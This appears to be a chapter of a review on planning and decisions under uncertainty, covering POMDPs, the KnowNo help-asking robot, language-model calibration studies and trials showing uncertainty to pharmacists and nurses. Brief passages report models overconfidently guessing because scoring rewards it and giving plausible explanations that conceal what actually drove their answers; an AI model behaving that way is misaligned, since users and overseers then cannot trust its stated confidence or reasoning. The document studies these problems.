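Qi and Poole's traveller sees for certain whether a bridge is open. Sensors are rarely that reliable, and some things, such as a faction's mood, are never directly visible. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standard models for such problems. A Markov decision process lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the planner doesn't know the current state. It keeps a belief, a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each action and observation.

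Suppose a robot thinks there is a 20% chance a corridor is blocked, and its sensor is right 90% of the time. A reading of "blocked" raises the probability to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. The planner can compute in advance whether the second reading would be worth the time. But the arithmetic assumes the sensor's errors are independent. If glare from a window caused one false reading, it will probably cause another.

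Hidden states make planning much harder. When states are visible, a computer can efficiently find the policy with the highest expected reward, but for POMDPs the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. Practical planners use approximations, such as letting the policy depend on only the last few observations.

### Planning against a range of probabilities

Both kinds of model need exact probabilities, and Badings and colleagues warn that the best policy is often very sensitive to small errors in those probabilities. A robust planner instead gives each probability a range and applies the maxmin rule, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

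In one example, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. In the worst case, the first state has a probability of 0.6, because the second state's probability can't exceed 0.4 and the two must sum to one. A planner can also assume the best case in each range. This is a poor way to keep a convoy safe, but it helps a learner explore by steering it towards options that might turn out well.

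Over many steps, the worst case can be too pessimistic. If a route has ten stretches, each safe with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99, the chance of getting through is 90% if every probability is at the top of its range and 60% if every one is at the bottom. Efficient robust methods usually let each probability take its worst value separately. This is reasonable if a single hostile faction controls the whole route, but too cautious if the ten ranges come from ten unrelated sets of records, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

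Caution also breaks a shortcut that ordinary route-finders depend on. They discard a partial route as soon as they find a better way to the same point. Galand and Perny (2007), in *Search for Choquet-optimal paths under uncertainty*, show that this can throw away the best route if the planner is averse to uncertainty. A simpler case than theirs has two roads to a junction and one road onwards, which is slow on dry days because of market traffic:

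| Minutes | Dry | Rain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First road to the junction | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second road to the junction | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Junction to the hospital | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Whole trip by the first road | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| Whole trip by the second road | 90 | 90 | **90** |

A worst-case planner that compared the two roads at the junction would discard the second one, although it gives the better trip. A planner that compared average times wouldn't make this mistake, because averages add up along the route. One of Galand and Perny's algorithms avoids it by discarding a partial route only if another is at least as good in every scenario. This is slower, because the program has to keep track of more partial routes.

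### Putting a learned model into the planner

A learned model can supply any of these inputs. A classifier could estimate the chance that a bridge is open from drone photographs. The spread of an ensemble's predictions could give a robust planner its range of probabilities, although, as described earlier, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction.

A third way is to plan on many possible worlds. Senanayake (2024) describes a Mars rover that can't see the ground behind a boulder in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*. If the rover's map stores a mean and a variance for the height of each spot, the rover can sample many plausible maps and check a route on each. Some will have flat ground behind the boulder, and others a pit two metres deep. The rover can then choose the route that is safe on nearly all the maps, or the one that uses the least power. Senanayake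 also warns that some uncertainty methods need so much computing or are so inaccurate that they defeat their purpose on a robot with limited hardware.

Engineers often don't test whether uncertainty estimates improve decisions. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews digital twins, which are computer models that use sensor data to track a physical system and feed decisions back to it. Errors can spread from one component to the next, yet developers usually build and test the components separately. They commonly judge a learned model by its accuracy on stored data rather than by the decisions it leads to. A fairer test is to run the same planner both with the uncertainty estimate and with only the best guess, and compare the results.

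### KnowNo: a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, made a comparison of this kind for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Their system, KnowNo, uses a large language model as the planner. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, it works like this:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
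2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. Scoring a single letter avoids a bias against steps that take more words to describe.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold, using 400 scenarios that people have labelled with the right answer.
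4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With invented scores of 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, and a threshold of 0.2, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will choose correctly, with help, in at least a preset share of new scenarios. Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a robot is calibrated on only one. To be 99% sure that a particular set of 400 scenarios gives at least 85% success, KnowNo therefore has to be calibrated for about 89% success.

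Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each step's list had a 90% chance of containing the right answer and the errors were independent, all ten lists in a ten-step task would be right only 35% of the time. Each scene also depends on what the robot has already done, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole task as one calibration case, whose score is the lowest that the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step task scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the task's score is 0.3. If a new task's score reaches the threshold, the correct option at every step does too, so the robot can apply the same threshold throughout without seeing the steps ahead. However, longer tasks tend to have lower minimum scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often.

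### What asking achieved

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. One method they compared it with, Simple Set, lists options until their scores add up to a fixed total, without calibration. They set that total so that both methods planned equally well, then compared how much help each needed.

| Task and target for correct plans | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help |
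|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks the robot completed. But KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials, so a person had to be available for nearly every trial. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without running the robot, 87% of the plans were still correct, but the system kept its guarantee only by asking a person for help in 86% of cases.

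It also has limits, as the table shows. The kitchen robot had the right plan 87% of the time but finished only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover physical failures such as dropping a bowl. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is complete and that the person always answers correctly. A robot calibrated in one kitchen would need new labels for a very different one.

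### Successors to KnowNo

Later systems mostly try to ask less often, or to ask only when a question can help. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible in the scene, so that an impossible option doesn't cause an unnecessary question. *CoFineLLM* (2025) includes the conformal step in the language model's training, teaching the planner to produce smaller prediction sets at the same coverage. Developers normally train the model without regard to uncertainty and add that step afterwards. In its tests, CoFineLLM significantly lowered the share of steps that needed a person's input, compared with existing methods.

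Another line of work separates unclear requests from impossible ones. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system by Park and colleagues that checks whether a request it is uncertain about is feasible. If the request is feasible, the system asks for clarification; otherwise, it declines. For example, there is no point in asking which bowl to put in the microwave if there is no microwave.

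The 2025 review *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* describes how made-up content accumulates as a language model plans further ahead, and names this as a major obstacle to long plans.

### Measuring doubt in a language model

KnowNo could estimate uncertainty from the probabilities a language model assigned to five lettered options. Most uses of language models have no such list of options, so developers rely on other signals.

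**Token probabilities.** A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes answers look less certain just because they are longer. A common alternative is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability the model gives to the word "True". Many companies don't let outside users see these probabilities.

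**Agreement in meaning.** The builder asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups, called semantic entropy. If four of ten answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "The capital of France is Paris", the entropy is 1.57 bits when they are counted as different strings, but the semantic entropy is zero because they all mean the same thing. If the question is about the capital of Australia, five answers of "Sydney" and five of "Canberra" give a semantic entropy of 1 bit. Ten answers of "Sydney" give zero even though the capital is Canberra, so this method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. It also requires ten runs instead of one.

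**Stated confidence.** The builder prompts the model to state its confidence in its answer. This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the stated number is itself generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Agreement is harder to define for an agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two differently worded database queries can return the same result, and that the same request to a website can have a different effect an hour later. Uncertainty can also come from a tool or a web page, and examining the model will not reveal it.

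### Stated confidence in 2026

Recent models can be well calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident.

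*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested the same two models as agents answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band, with an average confidence of about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Users therefore couldn't use its confidence to pick out the doubtful answers. Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, and was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

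*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 questions and used the Brier score to grade their stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true chance of being right. Two models scored better than the human tester.

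Models have some ability to forecast their success even on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. This ranking is useful for deciding what to try first, but it doesn't mean the probabilities are accurate.

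### Confidence over a long task

An agent's user mostly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, and confidence in the separate steps doesn't settle that. Lin and colleagues show why with a two-step task that depends on one coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance, and so does the task. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each step still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 25% in both cases. In general, if the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between them:

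chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two steps at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the steps were independent.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the product of the steps' average accuracies implied that 49% of runs would reach step 20 without an error, but 62% did. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct given that all earlier steps were, but too few runs remain error-free to estimate these probabilities for late steps.

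The agent also forecast at every step how likely it was to finish the chore. Early in a run the forecasts were 12 points too low, and in the last ten steps they were 42 points too high. Easy chores end early, so a run still going at step 40 is probably failing, and the agent's forecasts didn't take this into account. A forecast based only on the number of steps taken was much better at telling successful runs from failures. It scored 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's forecasts, where 0.5 is guessing. The stated forecasts of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.293, which is worse than guessing.

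The drift isn't confined to these small models. On questions that required looking up several articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early on and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 measurements. Its forecasts still ranked successes above failures better than the step count could, so which signal is more useful depends on the task. A builder should at least check that an agent's stated confidence predicts success better than the step count before relying on it.

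A single correction for all steps isn't enough. For an older model on the same questions, recalibration cut overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

An agent can revise its plan after an error, but this rarely led to success. Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through a run, on average, while stating 86% confidence in that step. In 60% of these runs, it later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but only 10% of them succeeded.

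### Scoring that rewards guessing

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, so a model whose developers select for high scores will learn to guess.

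They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure, because at 75% the expected score is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed, as Lin and colleagues explain, that a language model calibrated to its training text must sometimes make up facts of the kind that appear only once in that text. It does so at a rate at least equal to the share of such facts. This limit on what calibration can achieve applies to models that always answer, so it strengthens the case for letting models decline.

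Some tests, such as ConfidenceBench, now score confidence as well as answers. ConfidenceBench uses a Brier score, under which a model does best by stating its true belief. The near-perfect calibration on portraits in July 2026 suggests that developers can improve calibration, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% confidence as an agent suggests that the improvement doesn't carry over to every task. It is unclear how much scoring contributed to either result.

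### Requests that leave something out

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a language model talking to a person needs more than a better numerical estimate of its uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty comes from the user's request, which may leave out a fact or not make clear what kind of task it is. They cite a 2020 study by Min and colleagues in which 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous. More training can't remove this uncertainty, because even complete knowledge of the facts wouldn't reveal what the user meant.

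They propose research on how a model should detect such gaps, ask about them, and describe any remaining doubt. The description would include the possible answers, the reason the model can't choose between them, and the information that would settle the question. It should include as few answers as possible while still covering the plausible ones, much like a conformal prediction set written as a sentence.

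A 2024 study of how well language models ask clarifying questions had discouraging results. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3.5, recognised ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and people found only 53% of its follow-up questions helpful. That model is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues choose which question to ask by how much doubt it can remove, measured as the entropy of the answer now minus the average entropy after the user replies. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "send Alex the report". Two people called Alex are equally likely to be meant, and there is a 90% chance that "the report" is May's and a 10% chance that it is April's. Asking which Alex removes 1 bit of doubt and asking which report removes 0.47 bits, so asking about Alex is the better choice by this measure.

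The assistant may need to ask about the detail it is more sure of, if a mistake there would cost more. If it has a 50% chance of sending the report to the wrong Alex, at a cost of $10 in embarrassment, guessing has an expected cost of $5. If assuming that the user wants May's report carries a 10% chance of losing a $1,000 order, the expected cost is $100, so the assistant should ask about the report. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend judging a question by how much it improves the expected result. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an email, so the same level of doubt may justify a question before sending an email but not before opening a file.

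Kirchhof and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposals, including that models can learn to ask good questions by imitating past conversations, without any new theory. They accept this for routine work such as filling in a customer's form, where data is plentiful, but a model that copies a pattern may ask for something the user has already said. Asking too many questions also drives users away, and nobody has established where the limit is.

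Kirchhof and colleagues favour expressing uncertainty to people in words, citing users who trusted an answer blindly once the stated certainty was high enough. They consider numbers better when the output goes to a machine. KnowNo can compare a score with a threshold, but it would have to interpret a paragraph of caveats, as would a Bayesian network that needs an opinion for one of its leaves.

The more serious worry is that a model's well-written explanation of its uncertainty may not be true. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which something in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the model gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the cause. A model produces explanations of its uncertainty through the same process, so it could list three possibilities because such lists are common in its training text, even though its repeated answers all favour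 one. A builder can check for this by asking the question many times and comparing the spread of answers with the possibilities in the explanation.

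## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

Even an accurate uncertainty estimate does not help if the person deciding ignores or misreads it. The case for uncertainty-aware aids rests on the assumption that people who know how uncertain a system's output is will rely on it when it is probably right, and otherwise use their own judgement or look for more information. Researchers use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to reliability in this way. It takes experiments to find out whether displaying uncertainty produces this calibration.

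### Rapid trust calibration

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, propose that a system give an explanation and an uncertainty estimate with every output. People normally learn when to trust a tool by using it and seeing its mistakes, but they argue that a military coalition can't count on this. An analyst may have to use a partner's software for the first time during an operation, on data unlike its training data, and so has to judge each output as it arrives.

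In one example, a neural network identifies enemy vehicles from camera images. The network classifies a vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so the label may be wrong. An uncertainty estimate might not have revealed this, because the pattern was familiar and the network could have been confident.

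A second vehicle has a camouflage pattern that was not in the training data. The network outputs high epistemic uncertainty, which gives the analyst a reason not to trust the label. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst, because the features the network computes for such an unfamiliar image may be meaningless.

In this example, the explanation and the uncertainty estimate each reveal a failure that the other can miss. But Tomsett and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and it assumes that both methods work. The tests of evidential networks showed that a network may not assign high uncertainty to an unfamiliar image. Tomsett and colleagues note that some explanation methods fail basic checks, and that explanations can make people trust a system too much. They also cite a survey by van der Bles and colleagues, who found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty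 affects decisions. In 2020, rapid trust calibration was therefore a reasonable hypothesis with little direct evidence.

### Trust, agreement and decision quality

Some experiments on showing uncertainty to decision-makers measure how much people say they trust the system, some measure how often people accept its answers, and some measure whether people make better decisions. A display can improve one of these measures and worsen another. If a system is right 80% of the time, a display that leads everyone to accept every answer raises agreement to 100%, but it also stops people from correcting the 20% that are wrong.

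Wrong advice can hurt a decision more than correct advice helps it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made 24 classifications, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points when the advice was correct and fell by about 7 when it was wrong. An uncertainty display would help here if it made them more sceptical of wrong advice without making them equally sceptical of correct advice.

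Decision quality is the hardest of the three to measure. Hullman and colleagues point out that counting correct answers ignores luck and the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor who tests for melanoma hasn't necessarily made a bad decision if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's expected losses with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Most of the experiments below use simpler measures.

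Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in its source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. The meta-analysis addresses a worry developers sometimes have, that admitting doubt will reduce users' trust, but it covers communication in general rather than AI specifically, and it doesn't measure decisions.

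Reviews of healthcare AI are less encouraging about whether people trust these systems appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that only 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. Confidence signals were one of several influences on trust, along with the quality of explanations and feedback on the system's performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinical AI tools sometimes improve decisions and sometimes don't.

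### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

A randomised trial with pharmacists shows that the three outcomes do not always change together. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images and accept or reject each one. Every pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with AI help.

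Half the pharmacists saw only the AI's result on whether the pill matched in imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a histogram of predicted probabilities from 50 passes through a network with dropout. The researchers picked images on which the AI was wrong far more often than usual, to see how the pharmacists dealt with bad advice.

| Situation | Cases per 100 | Correct alone | Correct with plain AI | Correct with uncertainty shown |
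|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves the right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rejects the wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI rejects the right drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI approves the wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(The figures for pharmacists working alone are averages over all the right drugs and all the wrong ones.)

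The uncertainty display, a histogram, did better than the plain display in three of the four situations but worse overall. It did worse in the most common situation, where the AI had approved a correct prescription. The histogram made pharmacists doubt this correct advice, and they rejected 5.9% of these prescriptions, compared with 0.8% with the plain display.

Lester and colleagues emphasise that the uncertainty display protected pharmacists when the AI approved the wrong drug. However, each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions is very weak evidence. The results for wrongly rejected drugs, with 240 decisions in each group, are better evidence that the display reduced the harm from bad advice.

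Lester and colleagues also argue that unnecessary double-checks are better than giving a patient the wrong medicine. How many are acceptable depends on how common errors are. An average US community pharmacy dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week. If 1.5% are misfilled, the AI is always right, and pharmacists behave as they did in the trial, showing uncertainty would lead to about 61 more needless rejections a week and stop 0.8 more wrong drugs. That is nearly 80 needless rejections for each extra error caught, which could still be worthwhile if the drug is dangerous and a second look takes a few seconds. Pharmacists would probably reject fewer prescriptions in real work, though, where they don't see a misfilled bottle every few minutes.

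The uncertainty display also increased trust, and it made pharmacists faster except when the AI rejected a correct drug. A company that measured only trust and speed would consider the display a clear success. The comparison between the two displays is rough, because each group had 15 pharmacists and those who saw the histogram were about seven years younger on average.

The pharmacists could only accept or reject. The earlier analysis of choices suggested that second-order uncertainty is most useful to people who can find out more before deciding, so a test without that option may underrate it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants can either use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI explains its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

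### Nurses reading a forecast

Pharmacists could compare the pills themselves, but people who plan staffing weeks ahead depend more on the forecast. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. The 16 hospital staff who took part were 12 ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses.

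Each participant used three versions: a forecast line alone, the line with a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, and the line and band with a chart of how earlier forecasts had turned out. Both shaded versions had a note explaining that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

The participants were very good at finding the days that needed a staffing change, with average scores of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. They were much worse at reading the bands. When asked which days had the least certain forecast of absences, they scored 0.31 with the band alone and 0.50 with the band and the past forecasts. For the most certain forecast of care needs, the scores were 0.38 and 0.28. Many looked for the day when the band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest, and reading the note didn't correct this mistake.

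Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band. Adding the past forecasts brought it to 4.44, which was not reliably different from either. Lower confidence is good if the forecast really is uncertain and people adjust their plans accordingly, but it's hard to see it as good here because many participants had misunderstood where the uncertainty was. Confidence was also unrelated to how well they did on the tasks that all three versions shared, and the band had no significant effect on their trust ratings.

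Even participants who understood the band often didn't know how to respond to it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said they would schedule extra staff as a buffer when absences were hard to predict. The study was small, took place at one hospital and used bands that the researchers drew by hand, so it can't show how common these mistakes are elsewhere. But the participants were experienced professionals using a standard chart, so builders shouldn't assume that other users will read it correctly.

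### Confidence scores and hedged answers

A percentage is easier to read than a band, but reading it correctly may not be enough to improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict others' incomes with an AI's help. Confidence scores helped participants decide when to trust the AI, but the joint decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that a gain in accuracy also depends on whether people have enough knowledge the AI lacks to correct its errors.

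Hullman and colleagues argue that a person who has no information beyond what a well-calibrated model uses can't do better than follow its probabilities, but that the model's probability is no longer the right one for the decision if the person knows more. Suppose a model gives a mole in a photograph a 10% chance of being melanoma, which is correct on average for photographs like it. The patient then mentions that the mole has doubled in size in a month. A doctor who refers patients above 20% should not apply that threshold to the model's 10%. The people who can add the most to the model's prediction therefore have to adjust the displayed probability, and displays seldom help them do that.

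Earlier results on confidence scores also vary for other reasons. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which confidence percentages had little effect on how much people relied on the model when they could also see its overall accuracy.

Language models can express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used questions about obscure capital cities, so that participants had little basis for judging an answer except how certain it sounded. They relied heavily on the model by default. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as the one in the title, participants agreed with it less often and were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers.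 Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people in five groups decided whether to accept an AI's placements on a board. The group that got hedged messages and the group that could see the board made the best decisions, but found the interaction the least smooth. The group that got generic messages found it the smoothest and accepted almost everything. The group that got "self-hedged" messages, which the researchers consider practical to deploy, was not among the two best. Builders should therefore test the hedges their system will actually produce, rather than assume they work as well as ones written for an experiment.

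Where the doubt appears also makes a difference. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or parts of words, on relations between pieces of information, and on the whole answer:

- Marks on words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at finding its errors.
- Marks on relations made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They also said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information.
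- Marks on relations and on the whole answer both made people less confident in their own final answers.

The second result is the most worrying for a decision aid. One purpose of showing uncertainty is to get people to check the AI's output, but a detailed uncertainty map may give the impression that someone has already checked it.

### What a prediction set leaves open

Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't rank the answers it contains, so a user has no obvious way to choose between them. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have melanoma. (The shares are from Hullman and colleagues, with diseases added.) For one patient, the 95% set contains psoriasis and melanoma. A doctor could interpret it in several ways:

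| Interpretation | Chance of melanoma |
|---|---|
| There is a 95% chance that the answer is in the set, divided according to how common each disease is | 32% |
| The answer is in the set, and both diseases are equally likely | 50% |
| Prepare for the worst disease in the set | Not needed |
| Use the record of what patients with this same set turned out to have | Depends on the record |

If an urgent appointment is worthwhile only when the chance of melanoma is above 40%, the second and third doctors will book one but the first won't. None of them has made an arithmetic mistake. The set doesn't show whether the classifier gave melanoma a probability of 6% or 60%.

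The first interpretation also treats average coverage as a guarantee about one patient. Hullman and colleagues compare this to a common misreading of confidence intervals, in which people apply the stated 95% to the particular interval they see. The fourth interpretation is the soundest, but few doctors will have seen the same set often enough to use it.

Those who find sets useful can reply that people don't always need a ranking. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews by Lu and colleagues in which clinicians described using sets to rule out a condition that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide which patients had to stay in hospital. A set can also make a long list of labels less tiring to search. In an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues with about 1,000 labels, some participants looked at the set first to learn what to look for, while others chose a label and then checked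 whether the set contained it. Kiyani and colleagues also proved that someone who wants the best worst-case outcome needs only the set.

In a 2024 randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets, whose size varies with the difficulty of the case, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. The advantage may be modest, however. According to Hullman and colleagues, the largest benefit in the image-labelling study was on out-of-distribution images, where accuracy was only 4 percentage points higher than with a list of the top few answers and their softmax scores.

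Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could overrule it. This makes sense if people often reject a good set for bad reasons. But with 95% coverage, nobody who has to choose from the set can be right in more than 95% of cases, however much they know. That limit can fall far below 95% if conditions change. Doctors who had to choose from the kidney-disease models' sets would have been wrong about the second group of patients at least three times out of four. Requiring people to choose from the set therefore suits only settings where someone keeps measuring coverage and can remove the restriction quickly.

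### Showing the two kinds of doubt separately

Showing both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty seems natural, since they often call for different responses. People already talk about them differently. Tomsett and colleagues cite research in which people used words like "sure" and "confident" for doubt about what they knew, and "chance" or "probability" for doubt about random events.

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) observe in *Balancing the Unknown* that earlier experiments on AI advice showed participants either one kind of uncertainty or an undivided total. They ran two experiments in which people estimated house prices. In one, the display described the uncertainty as either aleatoric or epistemic, and in the other it showed both together. Their research questions concern how people's reliance on the advice changes, which could happen without their price estimates improving.

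In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines about what an autonomous prescribing system should show when it passes a case to them. When several treatments were reasonable and the research didn't favour one, they preferred a summary of the competing options. When the system had seen too few similar patients, more of them wanted it to make no recommendation. The cases were hypothetical, and clinicians may not make better decisions with the display they prefer.

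Separate figures for aleatoric uncertainty (from the data) and epistemic uncertainty (from the model's limited knowledge) have not been shown to improve decisions. The split depends on the model, and the two estimates can rank cases almost identically. It is safer to explain the difference in practical terms, such as "several treatments fit this patient" or "the system has seen few patients like this one", than to print two percentages with technical labels.

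### Choosing a display

Showing uncertainty as a number suits a user who compares it with a threshold, as in a referral rule. Frequencies may work better than percentages. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a 2024 skin-cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which a frequency format helped people judge when to rely on the AI and made them less likely to favour advice that confirmed their first opinion. For example, the display could show that 7 of 10 similar cases were cancer, provided that someone has checked that figure.

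A range is useful for quantities such as staffing levels or arrival times, but a shaded band is a risky default. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest colour-coded risk categories, or a written warning when the uncertainty passes a threshold, with the details available on request. They also recommend worked examples, since a definition didn't help their participants.

A set of possible answers is a good choice when the user wants to rule something out, or when there are too many possibilities to consider. Showing each answer's probability makes it clearer how to choose among them, as long as the probabilities are calibrated.

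The evidence for expressing uncertainty in words is strongest for language models, where a first-person hedge on the whole answer improved accuracy. Whether the model hedges should depend on a tested estimate of its uncertainty. If it hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check.

**Silence** means withholding the recommendation. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." By a rough estimate, the pharmacists' overall accuracy in the pharmacist trial would have been about 96.5% instead of 94.2% if the plain AI had withheld its advice in exactly the 18 cases where it was wrong, and the pharmacists had then done as well as they did alone. No real system can choose those cases perfectly, and withholding good advice would reduce the gain.

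A general warning is simpler than any of these because it needs no estimate for each case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment with 175 students who classified tissue samples for an invented disease. Some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. According to the paper's full title, warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A team should compare a more elaborate display with a warning like this before deploying it.

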